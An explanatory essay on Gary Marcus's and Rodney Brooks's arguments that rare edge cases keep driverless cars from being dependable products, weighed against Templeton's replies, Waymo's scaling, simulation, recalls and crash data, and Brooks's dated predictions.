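# The long tail of edge cases: Gary Marcus and Rodney Brooks on why demos are not products

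## What Marcus and Brooks claim

Gary Marcus and Rodney Brooks are prominent critics of optimistic forecasts about artificial intelligence. Since about 2016, both have argued that a machine's success in ordinary conditions is a poor guide to when people will be able to depend on it. Their main example is the driverless car. In this debate, an edge case is a situation that a system's builders did not plan for or that hardly appeared in its training data. The long tail is the full set of these situations, which are individually rare but collectively common.

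Marcus is a cognitive scientist and an emeritus professor at New York University. He spent years studying how children learn language, then started a machine-learning company that Uber bought. Brooks is a roboticist and an emeritus professor at MIT, where he directed the AI laboratory. He also co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Both men have ties to Robust.AI, which makes mobile robots for warehouses and factories. Brooks's *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (2025) lists it among the companies he co-founded, and Marcus's author page at Project Syndicate, *Gary Marcus*, calls him its founder.

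### The promises they were answering

In August 2016 Ford said it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals on the road within five years (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). In its press release, Ford described a "high-volume" vehicle for ride sharing (reprinted in Electrek, 2016). Uber was talking about 2020. Brooks kept a chart of twenty such forecasts by senior executives. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) noted that eighteen of them had target dates that passed by the end of 2025.

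Ford's release described the planned car as "SAE level 4-capable". The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) defines the levels by how much a person still has to do.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings at most | Drives |
| 1 | Helps with some tasks, such as keeping its speed or lane | Stays ready to take control at any time |
| 2 | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Watches the road and responds when the system fails to |
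| 3 | Drives itself in known, limited settings such as freeways | May look away, but must take over when needed |
| 4 | Drives itself within set limits, for example of area or weather | Nothing, inside those limits |
| 5 | Drives itself anywhere that driving is legal | Sets the destination |

Full autonomy means level 4 or 5, with no human ready to step in. A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver on board. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants who advise a car when it signals for help but don't steer it continuously. Much of the later scoring depends on whether a car that needs such advice has reached level 4. Brooks thinks such a car falls somewhat short.

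### Marcus on learning from examples

In the May 2016 interview *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, Marcus began by conceding that driverless cars were "terrific" in clear weather in Palo Alto. But he said they had trouble with snow, rain and anything they had not encountered before.

Marcus's explanation starts with how engineers build such systems. They gather a large set of examples, called training data, and adjust the software until it gives the right answer on them. Common things appear in the data thousands of times, while uncommon things appear a few times or never. Marcus mentioned the journalist Steven Levy's account of Google's driverless-car project, in which a great triumph of late 2015 was getting the cars to recognise leaves. Marcus welcomed this but said the cars still had to learn to recognise a great many other things on the road, and there would be much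 less data for the less common ones.

Few drivers have much experience of parades, but a driver who comes upon one can see the crowd and realize that it is sensible to stop and wait. Marcus thought a driverless car might do the same, or might fail to make sense of the crowd because a mass of bodies does not fit what the software has stored about individual pedestrians. The systems, in his words, "are just memorizing things", whereas humans reason about what an unfamiliar thing is and how it might have got there.

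More generally, Marcus argues that machine learning works to the extent that the training set resembles what he calls the test set, meaning whatever the system then meets in the real world. Developers can try a system and see that it seems to work, but they have no proof that it will keep working elsewhere. A car that has learned among the relaxed drivers of Palo Alto may do badly among New Yorkers. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis later told InfoQ that deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress, is often very effective if there is an immense amount of training data and if future cases are fundamentally similar to that data.

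This matters because a car has to be "almost 100 percent correct", as Marcus put it, whereas a program that recommends books can be wrong one time in four and nobody minds. A car also can't learn by failing harmlessly an enormous number of times, as game-playing programs do. On these premises, the last few percent are a different problem from the first ninety. Ordinary driving provides plenty of examples of common situations, but the remaining failures are concentrated where examples are scarcest.

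Marcus returned to the interview in August 2023 in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*. The California Public Utilities Commission had just allowed Cruise and Waymo to run robotaxis around the clock across San Francisco, and within a week *The New York Times* reported on a driverless car stuck in wet concrete. Marcus quoted his 2016 remarks at length and said that nearly every word still applied. However much data the cars learn from, he wrote, "there's always something new". He asked whether the industry had found the right technology for edge cases, and suggested that it look for other methods if it had not.

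The wet concrete incident is a good illustration but weak evidence. It shows that novel situations keep turning up, which nobody disputes, but one incident can't show how often, and human drivers have ended up in wet concrete too. Marcus also pointed to ten cars that stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their control centre. That communications failure is relevant to how much the cars depended on people elsewhere, but hardly relevant to whether software can learn to drive from examples. In the same essay, Marcus conceded that snow and rain were no longer quite the problem they had been in 2016. This is more awkward for his argument, because both were among his original examples and he did not discuss what had made them easier to handle over those seven years.

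### Brooks on the streets of Cambridgeport

In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* (2017), his main statement on the subject, Brooks disputed how soon driverless cars would arrive. He wrote that they will come and that human driving will probably disappear within the lifetimes of many of his readers, but he objected to the idea that this would happen "in the blink of an eye". Most of his examples come from Cambridgeport, the part of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where he then lived. Its narrow one-way streets have parked cars along both sides, so one stopped vehicle blocks everything behind it.

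One morning Brooks drove to the end of his one-way block, meaning to turn right at a T-junction onto another one-way street. Construction had closed that street just past the corner, and a small orange sign about a foot off the ground read "No Entry". Turning left meant driving the wrong way along the cross street for a block to reach a side street. Going back meant driving the wrong way along his own street, either in reverse or after turning around. The only strictly legal choice was to stay where he was. Brooks broke the law, and presumably so did everyone else who came that way.

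The software of an empty driverless car in the same spot has to notice the little sign and recognise that no lawful route remains. It then has to pick an unlawful route and deal with any oncoming driver, who is driving legally. A map helps only by showing how far the car must travel in the wrong direction. Empty cars will accumulate at the corner unless the software can break a rule, and then somebody has to decide when that is acceptable. A passenger could give the order, but Brooks asked whether a car should take it from a passenger with dementia. Elsewhere in the essay, he asked whether a passenger without a licence who gives detailed instructions is driving illegally.

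Brooks's second example, which follows from the pile-up, is police officers directing traffic by hand. They often wave drivers through red lights or hold them at green ones, and occasionally send them onto the pavement to get round an obstacle. A driverless car has to read the gesture and also judge who is making it. It should obey a police officer, even one wearing extra weather gear, as well as a school crossing guard or a road worker. It should probably not mount the pavement because a delivery driver blocking the road waves it on, and it should ignore a teenager gesturing for fun. An officer clearing a blocked junction can show human drivers in a few seconds who goes first, who goes second and so on. If the cars were empty, they would have to follow those gestures themselves, and Brooks was "pretty sure" that no deep learning network of the time had any hope of doing so.

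He then considered ways around it. Police could learn new gestures for driverless cars, but every manufacturer's cars would have to recognize the same set. Officers could instead carry a device that communicates with the cars directly, but someone would have to pay for it, train people to use it and get legislation passed in an unknown number of jurisdictions. Brooks raises similar practical questions through much of the essay, such as how a tow-truck operator can be certain that an empty car will not drive off while he is underneath it, and when a car should sound its horn. A gentle toot works on a driver who is texting but is rude behind someone helping a frail person out of a car. Better software would help with some of this, but it would not speed up changes to laws, standards and police training, which are the best support in the essay for expecting a long wait.

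Near the end, Brooks said he suspected that people will want cars that are "as intelligent as a human" to deal properly with every edge case. The remark is better read as a measure of how much everyday judgement goes into driving than as a claim that full autonomy must wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. The first reader to comment did take it as a claim about AGI. But Brooks followed the remark with a joke about whether such cars would accept the wages on offer, and in replies to other readers he said that all these problems would be solved with time, though in Cambridgeport that might take thirty years.

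Brooks has since drawn a more general lesson from building robots for sale. A product has to work for whoever buys it, whereas a demo shows a system under chosen or limited conditions. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics* (2024), he wrote that graduate students help a laboratory robot through its performance, but they are not there when a customer's robot attempts the same job for the 8,354th time. Viewers of a demo video do not learn how many takes it needed or how general the solution is, and sometimes a person was operating the robot remotely.

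"Demos aren't products" summarizes this view, but neither man used those words. Brooks comes closest when he writes that an impressive video is different from "working for a customer every time", and he subtitled his 2025 talk "Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient". In 2016, Marcus called videos of robots opening bottles "narrow demonstrations". In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Episode 25*), he used the term "robustness gap" for the distance between systems that work most of the time and systems that work nearly always. The phrase "demo-to-product gap" comes from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022 and used it in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

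### Wrong method or slow work

Marcus and Brooks use many of the same examples but make different arguments. Marcus blames the method. He argues that software that learns from examples will keep failing where examples are few, and that the remedy is to build in what people have and the software lacks: a model of the objects and people in a scene, a grasp of cause and effect, and some intuitive physics and psychology. He would keep deep learning as one component. Brooks focuses on how much work remains. His rule of thumb is that a robot technology needs ten or more years of steady improvement after the laboratory demo to work 99.9 percent of the time, and ten more years for each further nine. That means one failure in a thousand attempts after the first decade and one in ten thousand after the second. He bases the rule on nearly five decades in the field and gives no data for it. The rule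 doesn't specify which method engineers should use.

Marcus does not rule out driverless cars. He said in 2016 that all these problems "can be solved eventually", and that the open question was whether they were ten-year or fifty-year problems. Brooks thought the cars would need perception far beyond what deep learning had achieved by 2017, and might also need much more automated reasoning. The two disagree about what more time and data would achieve if the method stayed the same. Marcus expects new surprises to keep appearing, while Brooks expects failures to slowly become rarer.

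A car would count against Marcus's argument if it drove mainly from learned examples and coped with unfamiliar cities, weather and events at least as dependably as a careful human, without a matching new stock of data for each. Patel suggested to Karpathy that current models trained on language and images may already have enough common sense to understand a stranger waving traffic down the road, with no special training for it. Karpathy was not sure how much of that common sense models get without such training. If they do get it, Marcus's argument is weaker, because he thought this was where people had the advantage. A car that succeeded because engineers gave it hand-written rules and explicit models of the scene would not count against his argument, and might even support it. Isolated failures are weak evidence either way, since "always something new" is also true of human drivers. It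 is more useful to measure how often the car fails in new situations.

Brooks claims that the remaining edge cases will all be solved, but only after a long time, and he could be wrong in two ways. If robotaxis spread quickly to most large cities, including the difficult neighbourhoods, that would show he had overestimated the remaining work. If decades of effort left the same situations unsolved, that would count against his confidence that all of them can eventually be solved, and in favour of Marcus. The first error is fairly easy to check because Brooks published dated predictions in January 2018.

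Remote assistance makes both men's claims harder to test. Marcus wrote in 2023 that there were no truly self-driving cars yet, because every one on public roads had a safety driver on board or someone watching from a distance. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that Waymo only appears to have delivered cars that drive themselves, because its staff can still tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right. That is a fair reading of what companies promised in 2016, but under it a service with remote staff could carry passengers across a whole city for years and never count as evidence against either man. Brooks himself guessed in 2017, in reply to a reader, that remote operators would be part of the solution. A better measure is how often the cars need human help, which Brooks calls the key metric for the industry and says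 companies do not advertise.

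## Why rare situations are hard, and the case that they can be handled

A demo usually lasts a few miles, but a dependable car has to go millions of miles between serious mistakes, so a demo is statistically weak evidence that a car is dependable. Whether engineers can build a dependable car depends on how many kinds of trouble it could meet, and on whether learning to handle one kind also makes it better at handling others.

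### What a clean run rules out

Suppose a car has the same chance F of failing in every mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)^n, which is very close to e^(−nF) when F is small. After n miles without a failure, statisticians usually take the highest plausible failure rate to be the F that would give such a run only a 5 percent chance. Solving e^(−nF) = 0.05 gives a 95 percent upper bound of F = 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n.

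A flawless 20-mile demo therefore rules out only failure rates above about one every seven miles. After 1,000 miles without a failure, the upper bound is about one every 330 miles, a distance many commuters cover in a week or two. The car may be far better, but the run is too short to show it. These bounds also assume that the test miles resemble the miles to come. If the company chose the route, the weather and the time of day, the bounds hold only for those conditions.

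Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving in 2013. Even in the best case, with no deaths, a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to do that. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, a developer would have to observe 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20 percent, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

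Less serious harm is easier to measure because it is more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million miles without a reported injury would be enough. For deaths, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe before sale by test-driving alone and would need other methods as well.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of driverless cars for about thirty years, thinks the calculation leaves out several difficulties. In a message to a mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), he pointed out that every software update or change to the roads may invalidate the miles driven before it. The human rate is also hard to determine, and companies have an incentive to pick a flattering one. However, a new software version may be better than the old record suggests.

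### Two tails with the same failure rate

Even an accurate failure rate is not enough to predict how hard the remaining failures will be to remove. Suppose two cars each fail once per 1,000 miles. One has trouble with 100 kinds of situation, each of which it meets once per 100,000 miles, while the other has trouble with 100,000 kinds, each of which it meets once per 100 million miles.

| | Short tail | Long tail |
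|---|---|---|
| Kinds of trouble | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between meetings with any one kind | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Miles per failure at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Different kinds among the first 100 failures | about 63 | nearly always 100 |
| Miles per failure after engineers fix 100 kinds | no failures left | 1,001 |

The same amount of work solves the first car's problem but removes only 0.1 percent of the second's. A passenger or a journalist at a demo could not tell the two cars apart, but their engineers could by counting how often the same kind of failure recurs.

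In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Koopman made this comparison with larger numbers. He considered a car that meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles and is tested for a billion miles. If there are a hundred kinds of surprise, the testers see each about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, they see about 1 percent of them, and the fixes increase the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that such a distribution could defeat any process of driving, failing and fixing. "Heavy tail" is his usual term for the long tail.

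Koopman thinks driving has a long tail. In his 2018 slides he put a question mark after the idea, but in a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he treats it as what one should expect. His main reason is that ordinary things combine. Any car will have trained on pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and go. But the car should stay put if a road worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, until the worker turns the sign round. Fifty familiar features can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Most of those combinations call for no special behaviour, but nobody can list in advance the ones that do. Koopman doubts that the industry will solve this training problem in the foreseeable future. He says catching enough cases for acceptable safety is "easily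 a decade away", if it is possible at all.

He argues from examples and doesn't count how often failures repeat. He also defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and adds that any mistake not due to faulty equipment is by definition an edge case. By that definition, edge cases cause all the driving errors, whether there are many kinds of edge case or few.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs from the robotaxi company Waymo for unusual scenes. Software picked out 0.1 percent of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 percent of those, which left 0.03 percent of the total, or roughly 2,000 miles. Their examples include a flock of birds and a falling scooter. So unusual scenes are scarce, as Marcus says, but the figure doesn't show how many kinds there are or how often a car mishandles them. The search also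 relied partly on rules for categories the team had already thought of.

Fleet size also matters. Waymo has now driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. Over that distance, a fleet would meet about 86 percent of the kinds of surprise in the table's long tail at least once, but only about 0.2 percent of Koopman's rarer surprises, each of which turns up once per 100 billion miles. Learning from experience could work in the first case but would not work in practice in the second, and no published measurement cited here settles which is closer to real driving.

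### Templeton's replies to Brooks

Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who writes about driverless cars, made the opposing case in comments under Brooks's 2017 essay on edge cases. He thought Brooks had made the common mistake of noticing something on the road that looks difficult after a little thought and concluding that it will take decades to solve. Fifteen years earlier, he wrote, robots could not handle public roads at all, and the same reasoning would have ruled out the progress engineers had made since.

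Templeton argued that most of the teams already know about anything a person can observe on city streets or think up in a few months. Their fleets would gather thousands of human lifetimes of driving. Whenever a car encounters something strange, engineers can recreate the situation in a simulator, produce a thousand variants, and test every new version of the software on all of them. He expected federal rules to make companies publish sensor recordings of dangerous incidents, so that each company could test its cars on incidents the others had recorded.

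Templeton suggested several fallbacks for situations the simulator misses. A company can keep its cars, especially empty ones, off streets that are often blocked. A passenger can usually help, and if there isn't one, a person in a control centre can look through the car's cameras and decide what to do. Templeton accepted that the number of troublesome situations would never reach zero and might level off as new ones appeared. He thought the important question was when they would become rare enough to deploy the cars, since "Humans fail at strange road situations all the time, and we deploy them."

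Brooks replied that he talked regularly with the teams building the simulators, and that they all agreed the long tail would take a long time to fill out. He rejected the idea of avoiding difficult streets in Cambridgeport, where every street is difficult. Templeton's argument, he wrote, would mean no driverless cars in his neighbourhood. He accepted remote help, telling another reader that it was "tried and true". He had seen hospital robots in the United States whose remote operators took over when the robots got into trouble, and container cranes in Singapore that a person steered remotely for the last few metres. But he thought mobile networks, regulations and other infrastructure would need at least a decade to support even partial use of driverless cars.

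By the end, Brooks was "having trouble figuring out" what he and Templeton disagreed about. They differed mostly over what it means for driverless cars to have arrived. They could both be right, because Templeton's plan lets a company start on streets its cars can manage and expand from there, while Brooks was answering the executives' promises of driverless cars almost everywhere.

Templeton's reply is more damaging to Marcus's argument. Templeton grants that there will always be something new but denies that this prevents a useful service. For him to be right, the remaining failures have to be rare and mild enough for the public to accept. A car that crashes less often than human drivers overall but drives past stopped school buses may still be unacceptable.

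### Improvements that cover many cases

The two-tails example assumes that each fix removes one kind of trouble. This fits hand-written rules for individual situations, but a learned improvement may help with thousands of kinds, including some that nobody has encountered. A car with lidar, which measures the shape of its surroundings with laser light, can steer around an object it cannot identify. If it gets better at predicting how people move, it should do better around parades, street parties and football crowds without separate training on each.

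Suppose one such improvement halves failures across the whole long tail. Ten would take the car from one failure per 1,000 miles to about one per million miles, whereas a hundred separate fixes would take it only to one per 1,001 miles. The length of the tail would then matter much less than how well the software generalizes, an ability Marcus thinks these systems lack.

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested one route to broad improvement at Waymo. They trained 84 models of different sizes on 5.6 million miles of driving by human safety drivers. Each model received five seconds of traffic and predicted the next eleven. Prediction error fell roughly as a power law as training compute rose. Every tenfold increase in compute cut the error above a fixed floor by about the same proportion.

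They then adapted the models to drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or ended up far ahead of or far behind the human driver's position on the route. Models trained with more computing failed less often. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents this as the first sign that more data and computing can improve driving in the real world. The models could also learn to drive partly by watching other road users, which bears on the shortage of examples. They learned as much from ten miles of watching as from two or three miles of demonstration.

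These are good reasons to expect better driving on average. They are much weaker evidence about the long tail, because Baniodeh and colleagues did not report failures separately for common and rare scenes, and the total can fall while failures in rare scenes persist. They also cautioned that the range of computing they tested was too narrow to establish a power law for simulated driving, and they could not tell whether the floor was a property of traffic or of their data. The models received a map, the state of the traffic lights, and the position, size, speed and heading of each road user. These inputs do not show a police officer's raised hand, so the experiment could not test whether larger models would understand one.

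Waymo (2026) approached rare events more directly with the Waymo World Model, which generates artificial driving scenes. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can produce scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Engineers describe a scene in words, and the system produces matching camera and lidar data. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. Engineers can also change a recorded drive to see what would have happened if the car had acted differently.

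In his 2018 slides, Koopman objected that simulation "Only tests things you have thought of!" Generated scenes partly answer this, since one request can produce many variations and the underlying videos contain things that no driving team recorded. But someone still has to request an unusual scene, such as one with an elephant, and the harder cases may be combinations of ordinary things that nobody thinks to request. Waymo's announcement includes sample scenes but no figures for how much training or testing on them reduced failures on the road. In his later essay, Koopman bets that generated data will help but will not be enough.

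Waymo also says that simulation is not enough on its own. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, wrote that the company simulates so much because it is impossible to find every edge case on the road. He added that there is "no substitute" for miles without a human in the car, because they reveal situations that simulations may oversimplify. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Thirumalai said that systems that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands did not meet Waymo's safety standard on their own. Waymo adds a separate layer that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law. Axios noted that a company with a long head start benefits if everyone believes there is no shortcut.

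### Fixes, detours and remote help

Waymo's recall over school buses shows that engineers can know exactly what is wrong, have plenty of chances to collect examples, and still not fix it at the first attempt. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and then drove on. Waymo changed the software on November 17, 2025, and said it believed the cars now handled these stops better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But in mid-January the school district in Austin, Texas, said the violations had continued after both the update and the December recall, and that it had counted 24 in all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Nobody can check Waymo's comparison with human drivers without also knowing how many school buses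 the cars passed correctly.

Police hand signals, one of Brooks's main examples in 2017, were still a problem nine years later. Thirumalai wrote in August 2026 that Waymo uses a model trained on images and language to interpret an officer's signals at the scene of a collision. The model is too slow to control the car, so it supplies hints to faster software. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recall shows that broad knowledge of images and language had not made the cars reliable enough, though it doesn't show how often they misread an officer.

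Waymo also responded to its trouble on freeways by avoiding them, as Templeton had recommended for difficult streets. In June 2026 it had recalled cars that drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. California regulators banned its robotaxis from the state's freeways in November, after incidents that included a car trying to pass a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Avoiding difficult roads protects the public while engineers work on a fix, but it makes trips slower and the service smaller. It doesn't help with police officers and school buses, which a car can meet on almost any street.

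Remote help can in principle deal with any situation, provided the car requests it. Koopman thinks getting the car to do so is the hard part, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. He once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down only because something looked odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash he could not see, and he would have caught the leash if he had driven between them. If a self-driving car had detected a clear gap there, nothing would have prompted it to request help.

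If a car recognizes nine in ten of the situations it cannot handle, even perfect remote assistants would leave a tenth of its failures. Real assistants also need time to understand the scene and enough control to resolve it, and they will sometimes be wrong. Koopman adds that many cars may call at once, for example during a power cut. He still thinks robotaxis currently need remote assistants except in very restricted conditions. Templeton saw remote assistance as a sensible backup for rare cases, while Koopman sees it as a sign that the industry has already "admitted defeat" on training cars for everything. Both are describing the same arrangement, and its value depends on how reliably the cars ask for help and how many people are needed to answer.

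### Changing the bystanders

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, proposed reducing the number of surprises instead. In 2018 The Verge asked him whether a driverless car could cope with a pedestrian on a pogo stick if it had never encountered one. Ng thought many teams' cars could if the person was on a crosswalk, but said that bouncing down the middle of a highway would be really dangerous. He said developers should work with government "to ask people to be lawful and considerate" rather than build AI for the pogo-stick problem.

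In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, Brooks quoted these remarks and said he hoped Ng had not made them. The industry had promised cars that would fit into existing streets and eliminate traffic deaths, but now every pedestrian would need training to stay safe around them. Brooks wrote that if governments could change everyone's behaviour by asking, they could end drunk driving today and save many of those lives without driverless cars. He noted that driverless trains depend on barriers and separate tracks to keep people away, and he thought cities were more likely to restrict where driverless cars may go than to accept poor safety from them.

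Brooks's reply is harsher than the quoted remarks deserve. Ng was not excusing cars that hit people on crosswalks, and human drivers also rely on pedestrians to stay off highways. Templeton had suggested something similar when he proposed that cars send the authorities video of drivers who repeatedly block the street. But many edge cases would remain even if people behaved better. The children getting off a school bus, the officer directing traffic and the crew that closed the freeway lane were all behaving lawfully.

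## Brooks's predictions and the record on the road

Brooks made his argument testable on January 1, 2018, when he published a table of dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and space travel. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) wrote that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after someone has shown that it works. Most entries carry a "no earlier than" (NET) date, meaning he predicts that the event will not happen before that year. He promised to score the table every January 1 until 2050, and he has not changed the original wording.

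Four of the entries on driverless taxis cover most of the ground.

| Event | Not before | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A service in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and time of day | 2021 | Waymo offers more than this |
| Such a service in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo serves 15 cities or metropolitan areas |
| A service in one major US city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a limited area | 2032 | Disputed |
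| A service on all streets of Cambridgeport and of Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Waymo serves neither |

A NET date is wrong only if the event comes before it, so Brooks is right even if the event comes fifty years later or never. Someone who wrote 2050 beside every entry would have a nearly perfect score so far. Brooks therefore deserves credit mainly for dates that the event followed closely. The best by that test is his entry for ten major cities, which he dated no earlier than 2025. Waymo passed ten in 2026, although Brooks had also imagined that people would drive the same cars themselves at other times. His 2021 date was also close, though perhaps slightly late, since Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020.

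The executives did far worse than Brooks, who reported in January 2026 that none of their eighteen forecasts due by the end of 2025 had come true. Their task was harder, because a promise to deliver by a certain year fails if anything goes wrong. But the dispute in 2017 was about whether to believe those promises, and Brooks was right that people should not.

### Whether remote help counts

The 2032 entry is the hard one to score. Brooks (2025) wrote in that January's scorecard that Waymo had a San Francisco service that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He created a category called "hemming and hawing" instead of marking the entry as a miss. The category is for cases where a company appears to have delivered something early but has people helping out of sight. He also complained that the car chooses where to stop, sometimes half a block from his house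 in the rain.

In mid-2026 Brooks relaxed the rule for the 50-city entry. He wrote that he had originally meant "really driverless" taxis but would now count services whose remote staff can intervene, as long as no safety driver sits in a front seat. He then scored the entry as correct eighteen months early, because he did not think Waymo could reach fifty cities by the end of 2027. He left the 2032 entry open.

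There is a reasonable case for the strict rule. A forecast should be judged by what its words meant at the time, because otherwise an industry can meet any forecast by redefining its terms. Remote help also affects how fast robotaxis spread, which is what Brooks was forecasting. The main attraction of a robotaxi is saving a driver's wages, and paying remote staff reduces that saving.

The case against the rule is stronger. The entry describes what a passenger can buy, and Brooks's note beside it compares the service with Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis. He had guessed in 2017 that remote operators would be part of the solution, so their arrival can't have surprised him. Nobody outside the companies can check whether a service meets the rule, because the companies keep secret how much help the cars get. He also relaxed the rule where he thought this wouldn't hurt his score, but kept it where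 he would otherwise have lost a point.

If Brooks applied the relaxed rule to both entries, the 2032 date would be off by about eight years. His complaint about stopping places is a better defence, since a rider who can't choose the exact spot does not have "arbitrary" drop-off. But the alternative in his table was marked stops like those for buses, and a car that leaves people half a block from home is much more like a taxi than a bus.

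### Fifteen cities

Waymo operated in five US cities at the end of 2025. By November 2026 it operated in 15 cities or metropolitan areas and was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). It added Denver, San Diego and Tampa in early September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Over about a week in October, it also expanded its existing service areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

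This makes Brooks's early scoring of the 50-city entry less certain than he thought. In mid-2026 he expected Waymo to double to ten cities by the end of the year, so it would have had to quintuple in 2027 to reach 50. Waymo tripled to 15 instead, and another tripling would take it to 45. Counting cities instead of metropolitan areas would help it further, since it serves both San Francisco and San Jose, which are among the hundred biggest cities. But it would still have to open about 35 cities in a year after opening ten, so the 2028 date will probably hold.

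Waymo's American rivals were not adding to the total when Brooks reviewed them in mid-2026. Amazon's Zoox was running vehicles without steering wheels in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, and Brooks described the service as still not really available to the public. Tesla had started in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. It planned to reach six more cities by the end of that year but reached none. According to Brooks, who is scathing about Tesla, all its robotaxis still had a person on board or in a following car in mid-2026. Waymo already serves Las Vegas, San Francisco and Austin.

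Waymo can choose which cities to enter, and most of those it has chosen have mild winters. In January 2026 Brooks noted that it had made no promises about places with heavy snow. Waymo now serves Denver, which gets heavy snow, but its first winter of public service there has only just begun. The 2035 entry is harder to meet because Brooks specified "all streets", so a company can't avoid the difficult ones.

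### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo's published safety data are the best evidence of how well the cars drive, and the number of cities is a poor guide. The data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
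|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways. They weight it towards the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary within a city. For the second row, they also raise the human figure, because people fail to report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. They count every crash involving a Waymo in which anyone was injured, whoever was at fault.

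The method has appeared in peer-reviewed papers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, one of which covered the first 56.7 million miles. Citing that paper, Waymo reported that its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. With nearly five times the mileage, the figures are 93 and 96 percent. Most of those miles came after the ones in the paper, so there is no sign that growth has made the cars less safe.

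The average human driver is a low standard in some respects, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles accounted for old cars by comparing Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and still found 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo. Waymo has not been able to remove drunk drivers from the benchmark, because nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive.

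Other gaps matter more for the argument about edge cases. The data include almost no driving in snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo says it cannot yet draw conclusions about deaths alone, although its mileage is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet with no deaths would need.

Even with those limits, the record contradicts Brooks's claim in January 2025 that the promise of greater safety was "not holding up with real data". His examples came mainly from other companies, and Waymo's data firmly support that promise. The data also count against Marcus's warning that a car trained among one city's drivers might do badly among another's, since Waymo's rate of injury crashes is between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five areas. The mapping makes this weaker evidence against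 him, because his argument is about how software copes with places and events that nobody has prepared it for.

### How much help the cars get

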